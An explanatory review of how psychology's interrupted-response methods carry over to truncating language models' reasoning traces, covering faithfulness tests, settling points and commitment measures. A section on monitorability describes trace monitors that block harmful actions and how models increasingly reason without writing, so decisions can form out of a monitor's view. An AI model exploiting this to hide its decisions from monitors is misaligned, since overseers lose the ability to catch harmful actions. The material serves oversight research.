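# Measuring when a language model's decision forms, using interrupted-response methods from psychology

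## What interrupting a decision can reveal, in people and in language models

Interrupted-response methods measure when information becomes available to a decision. An experimenter asks a question, stops the person partway through working it out, and demands an immediate answer. People guess when stopped early, and their answers improve with later stops, up to the best they can do with unlimited time. The pattern of improvement shows how information became available over time. Psychologists developed these methods in the 1960s and 1970s to study perception and memory. More recently, AI researchers have done something similar with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They cut off the reasoning a model writes before it answers and make it answer from what remains.

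### Why reaction time is not enough

The obvious way to time a decision is to measure reaction time, the interval between the appearance of a stimulus (a word, a picture, a tone) and the start of the response. In *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, Pachella (1973) explains that researchers usually assume the person responds as soon as they have done what the task requires, without rushing or wasting time. On that assumption, reaction time is the least time in which the person could have produced a correct response.

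People choose how careful to be. Those who wait for more evidence answer later but make fewer errors, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Suppose two people take in evidence at the same pace, so that each would be right 70% of the time after 300 milliseconds and 90% of the time after 500. If one answers at 70% and the other waits for 90%, their reaction times will differ by 200 milliseconds even though their perception is the same. Telling both to be "as fast and as accurate as possible" doesn't help much, because each must still choose how much accuracy to give up for speed.

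Pachella describes how researchers usually clean the data afterwards. They drop responses that look too fast or too slow, along with every wrong answer. Dropping the wrong answers is odd, because the error rate is the best clue to how careful the person was being.

The mistake can change a scientific conclusion. White and Kitchen (2022), in *On the Need to Improve the Way Individual Differences in Cognitive Function…*, revisit an experiment in which adults over 65 were slower than college students to decide whether strings of letters were real words, and uncommon words slowed them down more. A statistical model that separates caution, bias, the time taken to press a button and the quality of the evidence indicated that the older adults processed words just as well, but were more cautious and slower to press the button. From the response times alone, a researcher could wrongly conclude that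 ageing weakens access to vocabulary. White and Kitchen call this error a reverse inference, because weak processing causes slow responses, but so do several other things.

Natural variation in a person's speed does not make up for the lack of control over processing time either. *Speed–accuracy trade-off?*, an analysis of 29 data sets from cognitive tasks, found no consistent relation between how long a person spent on a question and how accurate their answer was. One plausible reason is that people spend longer on questions they find hard. To measure how accuracy grows with processing time, researchers therefore have to set that time rather than just record it.

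### How psychologists took control of the clock

Robert Woodworth showed in his 1899 dissertation that the accuracy of a movement depends on its speed. In 1911, V. A. C. Henmon found the same tradeoff in choices when he asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by response time. But his participants answered whenever they felt ready.

In 1967, Schouten and Bekker had people respond at prescribed moments in a simple two-choice task. They found that accuracy depended on when people actually responded and hardly at all on the prescribed moment. This suggested that time pressure exposed a process that ran the same way whichever moment was prescribed.

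Average accuracy could also rise smoothly with time if each response were either a blind guess or a complete decision, and hurried people simply guessed more often. No one would then be answering from incomplete evidence. A. V. Reed tested this explanation in 1973 with what became the response-signal procedure, in which a cue at an unpredictable moment tells the person to answer at once. Participants had to wait until the stimulus disappeared before responding, so they could not guess at the start of the trial. Accuracy still rose with the time allowed. Quick guessing therefore could not be the full explanation, and partial information, meaning evidence that lifts a forced answer above chance before the decision is complete, became a serious candidate.

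Wayne Wickelgren argued in a 1977 article in *Acta Psychologica* that interrupting people at different times reveals more than a standard reaction-time experiment, which gives only an average speed and an average accuracy. Interruption gives a time-course curve, which plots accuracy against lag, the amount of processing allowed before the interruption. The curve has an intercept (when it leaves chance), a rate (how fast it then rises) and an asymptote (the level at which it ends), and two groups can differ in one of these but not the others. Heitz and Engle found such a case in 2007 when they compared people with high and low working memory on a task with distracting letters, using deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. When the distractors conflicted with the target, both groups began at about chance and ended at about the same accuracy, but the high-memory group's accuracy rose faster.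 A single average would have shown that this group did better, but not that the difference was in the rate.

Memory researchers also use the method, which *Adaptive changes of response criterion in recognition memory* credits to Reed. The paper points out that time-course data can help show whether different sources of information become available at different times. For instance, a face might feel familiar before one remembers where one saw it. Reaction times alone would not separate the two.

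### Cutting a model's reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Some models, such as those that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes, write out a chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, and because it is text, a researcher can stop it at any point.

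The procedure is called truncation. The researcher lets the model finish, keeps a copy of the trace, and deletes everything after a chosen point. Then comes the marker that normally closes the model's reasoning, followed by a few words such as "The answer is", known as the elicitation suffix. What the model writes next is its current answer at that point. The final answer is the one it gives when the same trace runs to its natural end. The parts of the two experiments line up like this:

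| Experiment on a person | Experiment on a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Prompt | A stimulus may vanish; the prompt stays available throughout |
| Lag, in milliseconds | Lag, in reasoning tokens kept | A token is not a fixed amount of thinking |
| Response signal | End-of-thinking marker with elicitation suffix | The suffix is extra text and may sway the answer |
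| Response | Forced answer | A person needs time to move; a model may go on reasoning as it answers |

In some respects, a language model is a better subject than a person. A researcher can cut one reasoning trace after every sentence and get a time-course curve for a single decision, whereas a psychologist can interrupt a person's decision only once and so has to average over many decisions. The model also writes the trace before the researcher cuts it, so anticipating a signal can't make it hurry or become more cautious.

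Lag is the weak point in the comparison between people and models because tokens, unlike milliseconds, are not equal units. One token may be a comma and the next the digit that settles the sum. The model also computes internally before it writes each token, and none of that computation appears in the trace. Even when the trace is cut at zero tokens, the model has already processed the whole question, which may be enough to answer an easy one.

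### The early-answering test of 2023

Most later truncation work builds on a test from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately represents the process behind the answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful because it is post-hoc, produced after the conclusion is already guaranteed. In that case, cutting the reasoning short should not change the answer.

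Lanham and colleagues mainly tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from primary-school science to algebra, and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. The samples averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards. The researchers cut each sample off before the first sentence and then after each sentence in turn, and each time asked the model for the single most likely answer. They counted how often that answer matched the one it gave with the complete reasoning.

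In one of their examples, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to work out what percentage of the whole population has at least four. Its reasoning restates the two figures in the first two sentences, multiplies them in the third to get 7.2%, and names the answer option in the fourth. We would expect the model to answer 7.2% if its reasoning were cut off after the third sentence, but if it gave the same answer when cut off after the first, it would not have needed to write the multiplication down.

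To compare tasks, the researchers used the area over the agreement curve. This area is zero if the forced answer matches the final one at every cut, and it grows the longer the two differ. On the algebra problems the area was 0.44, and the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the easiest science questions the area was 0.02, and on the three sets with the smallest areas the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers. The accuracy gained from reasoning predicted these differences poorly. For example, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point on a set of logic questions, yet that set had the second-largest area.

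Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring how often each model's answer changed between no reasoning and complete reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On simple addition, answers changed less as models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that reasoning can be faithful if one chooses the model and task carefully, and that a more capable model is often the worse choice.

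An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the rest of the text, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignored it. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with no reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change. In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and measured the area again. The area was larger than under truncation on all eight sets, at 0.07 against 0.02 on the easiest. So text whose removal left the answer unchanged could apparently still mislead the model when it contained a mistake, although some of the increase probably comes from letting the model write a new continuation. The researchers also acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning process to check any of these tests against.

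Another of their experiments bears on the lag row of the table. They replaced the reasoning with strings of dots of various lengths, up to that of the longest real sample, and accuracy did not rise. For that model at least, any benefit from a lag of 200 tokens depends on what those tokens contain.

Later researchers have kept the cut and refined the score. *LIFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason faithfully, takes the probability that a model gives to an answer *a* to question *q* after all the steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and compares it with the probability after only the steps before step *i*:

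$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

A score near zero means that the earlier steps had already more or less fixed the answer. The score is more sensitive than a count of matches. If the probability of an answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score would be about 0.59, but a count of matches could miss the change because the model's preferred option may stay the same.

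### Why anyone wants the measurement

Lanham and colleagues asked whether the written reasoning shaped the decision. That question now matters in practice because developers rely on reading the reasoning to catch models misbehaving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to use one language model to monitor another, with the monitor reviewing the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, and blocking harmful actions before they take effect.

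*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued for reading traces but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Later findings have mostly supported this warning. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's tests, some faster than it had expected.

One of those properties, how much a model can work out without writing anything down, matters a great deal here. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a broader set of tasks to estimate the task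 length, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the model did too well for the test to give a precise figure. The same group's earlier median forecast was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The trend looks set to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to base models that predict text more accurately, which developers are trying to build, and forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

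A monitor that reads the trace can observe a decision forming only if the decision forms in the trace. Suppose an agent's forced answer is "delete the files" at the first cut, and its trace then spends two pages weighing the options. Those pages may still be informative, but they won't contain the moment of choice. If the forced answer switches halfway down the second page, there is a change for the monitor to detect, and the researcher knows roughly how much text lies between the switch and the action. The institute's figures also show that questions that needed written reasoning a year ago may no longer need it. This matters when designing such an experiment, because a curve that starts at its ceiling provides very little information about timing.

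The remaining motive is to save computing time. A model that reaches its answer a third of the way through a trace generates the other two thirds without changing that answer, so stopping there would save most of the computing time. But researchers find that point by comparing each forced answer with the one at the end of the full trace, which a system that stops early never produces.

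## Choosing which event counts as the decision

Forcing a model to answer after every step of a trace produces a list of answers, usually with the probability the model gives to each, known as its confidence. Researchers have to choose which event in this list counts as the decision. They have chosen different ones, so two papers can date the decision very differently even when their traces look alike.

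### Five events in one trace

Take an invented example. A model answers a multiple-choice question with options A to D and reasons in seven steps. A researcher forces an answer before the first step and after each one:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer | C | C | B | C | D | D | D | D |
| Confidence | .30 | .35 | .40 | .38 | .55 | .60 | .95 | .97 |

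The final answer is D. At least five events could count as the decision:

| Event | Rule | Where it falls here |
|---|---|---|
| Settling point | First step from which every current answer equals the final answer | Step 4 |
| First confident answer | First current answer whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold | Step 2, 4 or 6, for thresholds of .40, .50 and .90 |
| Largest rise | Step with the biggest gain in confidence over the step before | Step 6 |
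| Reliable continuation | First step from which fresh continuations nearly always reach the final answer | Needs new samples; say step 6 |
| Readable answer | First step at which a probe can read the final answer inside the model | Needs a trained probe; say step 3 |

The settling point ignores confidence. At step 4 the model gives D a probability of only .55, but it counts as settled because its answer doesn't change again. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest rise as its boundary, which shows when the model became sure. In this example, the answer has already been D for two steps by then.

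A confidence threshold can select an answer other than the model's final one. At .40, it selects B, which the model drops one step later. Methods for saving computing time use thresholds anyway, because they have to act before a final answer exists. The method in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), for instance, combines evidence from the last few steps into a score for each candidate answer and stops the reasoning once the best score is high enough.

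A fresh continuation is a new sample of the rest of the reasoning, drawn from the same truncated trace. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) draws 16 and measures the share that reach the original final answer. Suppose a researcher draws 20 at each cut, and 12 reach D at step 4, 15 at step 5 and 19 at step 6. The model had settled on D by step 4 in the sense that most continuations reach it, but 8 of the 20 still do not. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, might detect D at step 3, while the forced answer is still C. With a related tool, *MicroLens* (2026) finds the answer "Canberra" inside a small model at the question mark, before the model has written any reasoning.

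Papers use the word "commitment" for several of these events. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), it means the settling point of a forced action. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) uses it for the probability that the current answer is correct, whether or not the model will keep that answer. The strict sense is more useful. In that sense, a model is committed when its current answer is its final one and further reasoning would very rarely change it. In the example, this is true from step 6.

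Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, combine a settling point with a confidence threshold. For yes-or-no questions they define the commitment time as

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{\,t : a_t = a^{*},\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^{*}\ \text{for all}\ s \ge t\,\}$$

where *t* and *s* count tokens before the answer appears in the text, *a*ₜ is the answer the model prefers at token *t*, *a*\* is the answer it eventually gives, and δₜ is the log-odds between yes and no. They set γ to 2, which corresponds to a confidence of about .88. On the invented trace, a threshold of .88 would again give step 6. Their main task asked a small model whether the sum of four numbers was even and made it write the verdict on the last of five lines. On average the model met the definition 17 tokens before the verdict appeared, in a response that took 43 tokens to get there.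 On a second task, comparing two sums, the model was right only 84% of the time, and it committed to wrong answers in the same way. The measure follows the model's own answer and carries no information about the truth.

The choice should depend on what the researcher wants to know. The settling point suits a researcher asking how much of a trace the model could have skipped. A researcher who wants to step in before an agent acts needs to know how late the outcome could still have changed, and fresh continuations come closer to measuring that. A response-signal experiment on people has no settling point, because each trial yields only one answer.

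### Counting the switches

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured settling by truncating each trace after every sentence and forcing an answer each time, a method they call forced answer completion. The tasks were 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 maths questions with numeric answers, 1,000 questions that required the model to write a search query, and 1,000 requests that required it to choose a tool. Most of the models came from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

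Search queries are harder to compare than letters because two queries can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Datta and colleagues turned each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning and treated two queries as equal if their lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. A stricter cutoff would produce more switches and later settling points.

Their main quantity is the index of the last switch,

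$$t^{*} = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

where *A*ᵢ is the current answer after step *i*, and *t*\* is −1 if the answer never changes. The settling point is *t*\* + 1. In the invented trace the last switch is from step 3 to step 4, so *t*\* is 3.

Real traces often contain brief flips like the one from C to B and back. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the study, made about two per multiple-choice trace and more than three per maths trace, counting departures of up to three steps. The settling point depends only on the last disagreement, so flips before that have no effect, but one stray answer near the end can make the settling point later by most of the trace's length.

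To deal with this, Datta and colleagues smooth the list with a rule they call hold-for-*k*, which accepts a new answer only once it has lasted *k* steps in a row. With *k* = 2, the invented trace becomes C, C, C, C, C, D, D, D. This removes the flip to B and leaves one switch instead of three, but it also moves the settling point from step 4 to step 5, because the rule delays every real change by *k* − 1 steps. The rule can also delete a real change. If D had first appeared at step 7, the smoothed trace would have been C throughout, although the model's answer was D.

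On the maths questions, smoothing cut Qwen3-4B's average number of switches from 7.2 to 1.6 and raised the number of tokens after the last switch from 847 to 1,193. On the much shorter search traces, it cut the number of tokens after the last switch from 148 to 107. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, smoothing raised the share of search traces with no switch from 75% to 97% at the high reasoning setting. Some of the switches removed may have been genuine late decisions.

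The headline results for Qwen3-4B are that the model switches answers in only 32% of queries and writes an average of 760 more tokens after its last switch. Both figures are closer to the smoothed data than to the raw data. Averaged across the four tasks, the model writes 756 tokens after its last switch in the smoothed data and 549 in the raw data. Counting every query equally, 31% of smoothed traces contain a switch, compared with 37% of raw traces.

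The token average also seems to leave out traces that never switch. All the reasoning in such a trace should count as coming after the decision, but on tool selection, where 99% of smoothed traces never switched, the reported share of reasoning after the decision is only 57%. If the average does leave these traces out, about 12 of the 1,000 tool-selection traces account for a quarter of the 760-token average.

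The pooled 32% also combines tasks with very different rates. In the raw data, the answer changed at least once in 81% of maths traces, 47% of search traces, 41% of multiple-choice traces and 2% of tool-selection traces. Maths answers needed the reasoning, since removing all of it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 60 percentage points on those questions, compared with 15 on multiple choice.

Datta and colleagues also tried three harder sets of questions and report that 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last switch, again after smoothing. Without smoothing, the range was 16% to 50%. On the 2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, smoothing raised the share from 16% to 33%. A large part of the reasoning still came after the last switch on most of these tasks, but the exact share depends on what the researcher treats as noise.

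### Why settling figures disagree

In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained models to stop reasoning once their answers had settled. To estimate how much reasoning this could save, they sampled 500 traces from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems. In 87.8% of the traces, the model reached a correct answer early and kept it at every later cut. Among those traces, the median settling point was 21% of the way through.

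Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, did much the same with Qwen3.5-9B on 3,551 problems in mathematics, science, logic and code, and found a median of 36%. It would be easy to conclude that the larger, newer model takes longer to make up its mind. But the two figures, and the one from Datta and colleagues for maths, come from different measurements:

| | Brown and colleagues | Lorup | Datta and colleagues |
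|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-4B |
| Forced answers | Up to 40 per trace, at least 16 tokens apart | Every 2,048 tokens | After every sentence |
| Traces counted | Those with an early, lasting correct answer | All | Apparently those with a switch |
| Result | Median settling point at 21% of the trace | Median settling point at 36% | 43% of tokens after the last switch (unsmoothed) |

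The median of 21% from Brown and colleagues excludes the 12% of traces that never reached a lasting correct answer before the end. Lorup includes every trace. If a trace settles early on a wrong answer, Lorup records when it settled, and only a trace that never settles early is counted as settling at its last token. Including the missing 12% would probably not change Brown and colleagues' median much. Even if all of those traces had settled at the very end, the median would move only to the point by which 57% of the others had settled.

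Studying only correct answers also biases the results towards early settling. On Lorup's harder problems, 65% of the reasoning came after the settling point in traces that ended correctly, 59% in traces that ended wrongly, and only 36% in traces that hit the limit of 32,000 tokens. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) instead covers only wrong answers to questions about images, with five checkpoints per trace. It reports that 33.8% of these errors had settled by the midpoint, a figure that can't be compared with either median.

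Even within Lorup's data, the share of reasoning that comes after the settling point depends on whether it is measured per trace or across all tokens. On the harder problems, the median trace settles 35% of the way through, so 65% of its reasoning comes afterward. But only 54% of all the tokens the model wrote on those problems came after a settling point. Long traces contribute more tokens to the total, and the longest ones tend to settle late or not at all.

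The spacing of the forced answers can push the figure in either direction. With a forced answer every 2,048 tokens, an answer that settles at token 2,100 is recorded as settling at token 4,096. A trace shorter than 3,072 tokens gets no forced answer before its end, so Lorup counts it as unsettled until then. Lorup therefore calls the measure conservative. But wide spacing also hides brief changes, which can make the decision look earlier than it was. Suppose the model in the invented trace had gone back to C at step 5 only. Its settling point would be step 6, but a researcher who forced answers only at even steps would still put it at step 4. A little evidence suggests that this happens. In 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found 5 that lost an early correct answer when they forced answers every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and 7 when they forced them every 256. So Lorup's figure is not strictly a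 lower bound on the reasoning that follows the decision.

Brown and colleagues and Datta and colleagues used the same model, apparently on questions from the same collection, but got very different results. In one study, 43% of the tokens come after the last switch, which seems to put the typical decision past the middle of the trace. The other study puts it a fifth of the way in. Two choices of method can make the decision look later without any difference in how the model reasons. Forcing an answer after every sentence catches more stray changes of answer, and leaving out the 19% of maths traces that never switched removes all the traces that settled earliest.

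Some differences between tasks are probably real. In an arithmetic experiment, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the point after which the model's answer stayed correct. Depending on the condition, 40% to 84% of traces reached that point only at the very end, even though the model could often give the right answer straight from the question.

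Dating decisions by reading the trace gives yet another figure. Lorup searched the traces for explicit statements such as "the answer is …" and took the first one that all later statements agreed with. On the harder problems, only 8% of the reasoning came after that statement, whereas 54% came after the decision point found by forcing answers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where an agent repeatedly chose one of four directions, the text contained an identifiable commitment in only 753 of 1,276 decisions.

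### Settling points need hindsight

We can identify a settling point only after the model finishes reasoning, because the definition refers to the final answer. At step 4 of the invented trace, D has appeared once, as B had at step 2, so the answers so far don't show whether D will last. A rule that stopped the reasoning once two consecutive forced answers agreed would have stopped it at step 1 and returned C.

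Brown and colleagues give a real case, a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107°. The model first gave 107 at 1,235 tokens, later changed to 106, and returned to 107 for good at 1,573. A researcher looking only at the first 1,235 tokens would have had no reason to expect the change to 106.

In Lorup's data, stopping every trace on the harder problems at its settling point, which can only be identified in hindsight, would have used 44% of the tokens and changed no answers. Stopping once three forced answers in a row agreed would have used 45% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. On the second, mostly easier set of problems, the loss was 2.4 points. The model often gives the same forced answer several times in a row before revising it, presumably more often on hard problems.

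Other models behave similarly. On olympiad problems, *CALM* (2026) finds that the answer at the first agreement is right 46.0% of the time, against 56.4% after the full reasoning. *VERS* (2026) waits for four agreeing answers in a row, but returning the agreed answer still scores 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue. Only part of that loss comes from stopping early, since the model lost just 3.9 points when it stopped at the same place but wrote out its answer normally.

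The text a model has written so far contains some information about whether its current answer will last. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to raise the probability of its end-of-thinking marker once its answer had settled. They then compared pairs of traces cut at the same length, in which both current answers were correct but only one would stay correct. The trained model gave the higher stopping probability to the lasting answer about 70% of the time, while the original model did no better than chance. That accuracy is useful for saving tokens but far too low to identify a decision as it happens.

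### Answers that never change

When every current answer equals the final one, the settling point is step 0. Datta and colleagues take this to mean that the answer was fixed from the earliest stage of generation, and for some traces that must be right. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases in which a surface feature of the task fixes the answer at the outset, and the answer stays the same even though the model's reasoning later touches on the premise that should overturn it.

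The other possibility is a lucky default. A model forced to answer without reasoning must still pick an option, and that option may match the answer it later reaches by reasoning. If the invented trace kept its confidences but all eight current answers were D, the settling point would move to step 0. The probability of D there is .30, barely above the .25 expected from guessing evenly among the options, and confidence still jumps at step 6. In this case the model starts with a guess and then works out that the answer is D, but the list of answers alone would wrongly suggest that it decided before reasoning.

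A default answer is more likely to match the final answer when there are few options, which may partly explain why 59% of the multiple-choice traces from Qwen3-4B never changed, compared with 19% of the maths traces. To estimate the effect roughly, we can assume that every undecided trace begins with one of four letters at random and keeps it unless the reasoning leads to another. A quarter of those traces would then never change. Under this assumption, the 59% would consist of about 45% that were decided at the start and 14% that started with the final answer by chance. Real defaults are not random, since a model may favour a particular letter or the most plausible-looking option, so the true split could be quite different.

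Scalena and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping every trace in which the model is already right without reasoning, so their results describe only the questions on which reasoning helped. A researcher who wants to keep the other traces can at least report the confidence at step 0 next to the settling point. On multiple-choice questions, the researcher can also shuffle the options and ask again, to check whether the model worked out its answer from the question or just prefers a letter. If it worked out the answer, it should choose the same option under its new letter.

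## Designing the interruption

The most important choice in designing the interruption is whether the person or model knows the time limit beforehand. People who know the limit can change how they decide, and the experiment then measures the changed process.

### How psychologists interrupt people

In a deadline procedure, the experimenter announces a time limit, such as 500 milliseconds, keeps it for a whole block of trials, and changes it for the next block. Participants may answer at any time before the limit, and a tone or message signals a late answer. Three limits are enough to describe a simple curve, but researchers often use five to eight. They choose limits that cover more than the range of people's unhurried response times, and shuffle the blocks so that practice doesn't favour one limit.

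In a response-signal procedure, the cue is usually a tone, and participants must answer within about 300 milliseconds of hearing it. The delay before the cue varies randomly between trials, from almost nothing to a second or more. Because participants can't predict the delay, they should start every trial in the same state, so that only the processing time differs. They need practice to answer as soon as they hear the cue and to hold back an answer they already have until then.

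In 1988, David Meyer and colleagues combined free and interrupted responses in a method called titration. Participants answer when they are ready, but on some trials a signal arrives first and they must answer at once. They don't know which trials will have a signal, so they have reason to treat every trial as an ordinary reaction-time trial. The interrupted answers include both finished and unfinished decisions, and separating them takes further analysis.

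In studies of sentence comprehension, Brian McElree and colleagues used a procedure that collects several responses in each trial. The participant hears a series of tones a few hundred milliseconds apart and presses a key at each one to give their current judgement, such as whether the sentence is acceptable. This gives a time-course curve for a single trial, but each press may influence the next. For example, someone who has pressed "acceptable" three times may be reluctant to switch.

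Forced-response timing fixes the moment of the response and varies when the stimulus appears. In a 2016 experiment by Adrian Haith and colleagues, participants heard a regular series of tones and had to start reaching for a target on the last tone. The researchers varied how long before that tone they revealed the target's position. People could reach accurately about 80 milliseconds sooner than their ordinary reaction times suggested, so about a third of the reaction time was not needed to prepare the movement.

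Robert Hardwick and colleagues used the same method in 2019 to study habits. Participants practised pressing particular keys for particular symbols for four days, and then the researchers changed the pairings. With enough time, people pressed the new key. When they had only about 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old one. An early forced answer can therefore be systematically wrong. An experiment that let people respond in their own time would miss the old habit, because they correct it before they respond.

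Each procedure has a rough counterpart for language models:

| Human procedure | What it holds constant | Model counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked deadline | The time limit within a block | Announced token budget or reasoning-effort setting |
| Response signal | The person's state at the start of a trial | Cutting a trace that the model wrote without warning |
| Titration | The habit of answering when ready | A complete trace plus a cut copy of it |
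| Repeated responses | The decision being followed | Many cut copies of one trace |
| Forced-response timing | The moment of the response | None in common use; one could fix where the answer must appear and vary when a key fact arrives |

### How a known deadline changes the decision

In evidence-accumulation models, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold that triggers a decision. In these models, someone who knows that time is short can lower the threshold before the trial starts, lower it gradually as the deadline approaches, or guess more often. Each of these changes makes answers faster and less accurate without changing how quickly the person takes in evidence.

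Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, found signs that people lower their decision threshold both before a trial and during it. Twenty-one people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with no time limit in one condition and a 1.4-second limit in the other. The penalty for a late answer was ten times the penalty for a wrong one. The deadline cut the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 87% to 78%.

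The slowest answers under the deadline were the least accurate. By 1.4 seconds, estimated accuracy had fallen to 50%, no better than guessing, which is consistent with people requiring less and less evidence as time ran out. Peak accuracy was 84% under the deadline and 90% without it, so people also seem to have started with a lower evidence threshold.

*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) found much weaker evidence of a falling threshold. Its ten participants judged similar moving dots with deadlines of 800 and 1,000 milliseconds. Accuracy declined only slightly for slower answers and stayed above chance near the deadline. A model with a constant threshold throughout each trial could explain the decline. Karşılar and colleagues suggest that such decisions may be too short for people to adjust partway through. Murphy and colleagues gave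 people more time and a very strong reason not to be late, which may explain the difference. Neither result rules out a change of threshold before the trial begins, which alone would make a deadline curve hard to interpret.

A random signal should prevent that kind of preparation, though the preparation may matter less than psychologists feared, at least in some tasks. When Jeff Miller and colleagues compared random and predictable signals in 2008, people answered more slowly and more accurately with random ones, but both sets of results fell on the same speed–accuracy curve.

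### Deadlines and signals in the same experiment

Michael Dambacher and Ronald Hübner compared the two procedures in 2013. Participants saw a digit for 165 milliseconds and decided whether it was odd or even. The distractors on either side of it were either neutral symbols or digits that called for the opposite answer. In the deadline condition, people had to answer within 375, 450, 550, 650 or 750 milliseconds. In the signal condition, a tone sounded 300 milliseconds before each of those limits, and people had to answer between the tone and the limit.

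The three experiments had 26, 22 and 22 students. In the first, the timing of both deadlines and signals stayed the same throughout a block. In the other two, the signals came at random times. Students in the third also earned money according to their performance, to test which procedure was more open to strategy.

| | Deadline | Response signal |
|---|---|---|
| Range of mean response times, first experiment | 294–449 ms | 307–600 ms |
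| Range of accuracy, first experiment | 60–94% | 61–99% |
| Answers outside the allowed window, all three experiments | About 1% | 4.5–9.4% |
| Mean points, flat pay and then performance pay | 6,969 and 8,425 | 6,980 and 7,194 |
| Effect of distractors at the longest interval | Remained | Disappeared |

Performance pay raised the score by 21% with deadlines but only 3% with signals, and the 3% increase was too small to be reliable. This supports the view that people can adapt to a deadline more easily than to a random signal. The deadline also gave poor control over processing time. Even when people had 750 milliseconds, their average response time never exceeded 449 milliseconds, though they could have been more accurate by waiting.

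The signal had drawbacks too. With neutral distractors, people in the first experiment needed 16 to 19 milliseconds longer to reach the same accuracy, presumably because they had to listen for the tone as well as judge the digit. At the longest lag, the difference between easy and hard trials vanished, because people who finished an easy trial early had to wait for the tone, which gave the slower decisions on hard trials time to catch up. A researcher who looked only at that lag would have concluded that the distractors had no effect.

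Both procedures affect what researchers observe about the decision. The signal is better for tracking one process over time, while the deadline is better for measuring how well people can do when they plan for a time limit. The same distinction applies to models.

### Telling a model how long it has

An announced budget works like a deadline. A researcher can tell a model to reason for at most 500 tokens, or use the low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings that some developers provide. Either way, the limit is in place before the model writes its first token and can affect everything it writes. A trace written under a 500-token budget therefore usually differs from the first 500 tokens of an unrestricted trace. For instance, the model might skip its checks or go straight to the most likely method.

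Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 60% with a budget of 500 tokens to 80% with a budget of 2,000. We then know how well the model does under each budget, but not how accurate it would be if we interrupted an unrestricted trace at token 500. That accuracy could be only 40% if the model spends its first few hundred tokens restating the problem.

Words about time can also change a model's answer without changing how much time it has. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, adapted an experiment in which people judge whether someone has broken a rule. In some cases, a person breaks the wording of a rule but not its purpose, for example by wearing brand new shoes in a flat where shoes are banned to keep the floor clean. People who had to answer within 4 seconds gave more weight to the purpose, and people who had to wait 15 seconds before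 answering gave more weight to the wording.

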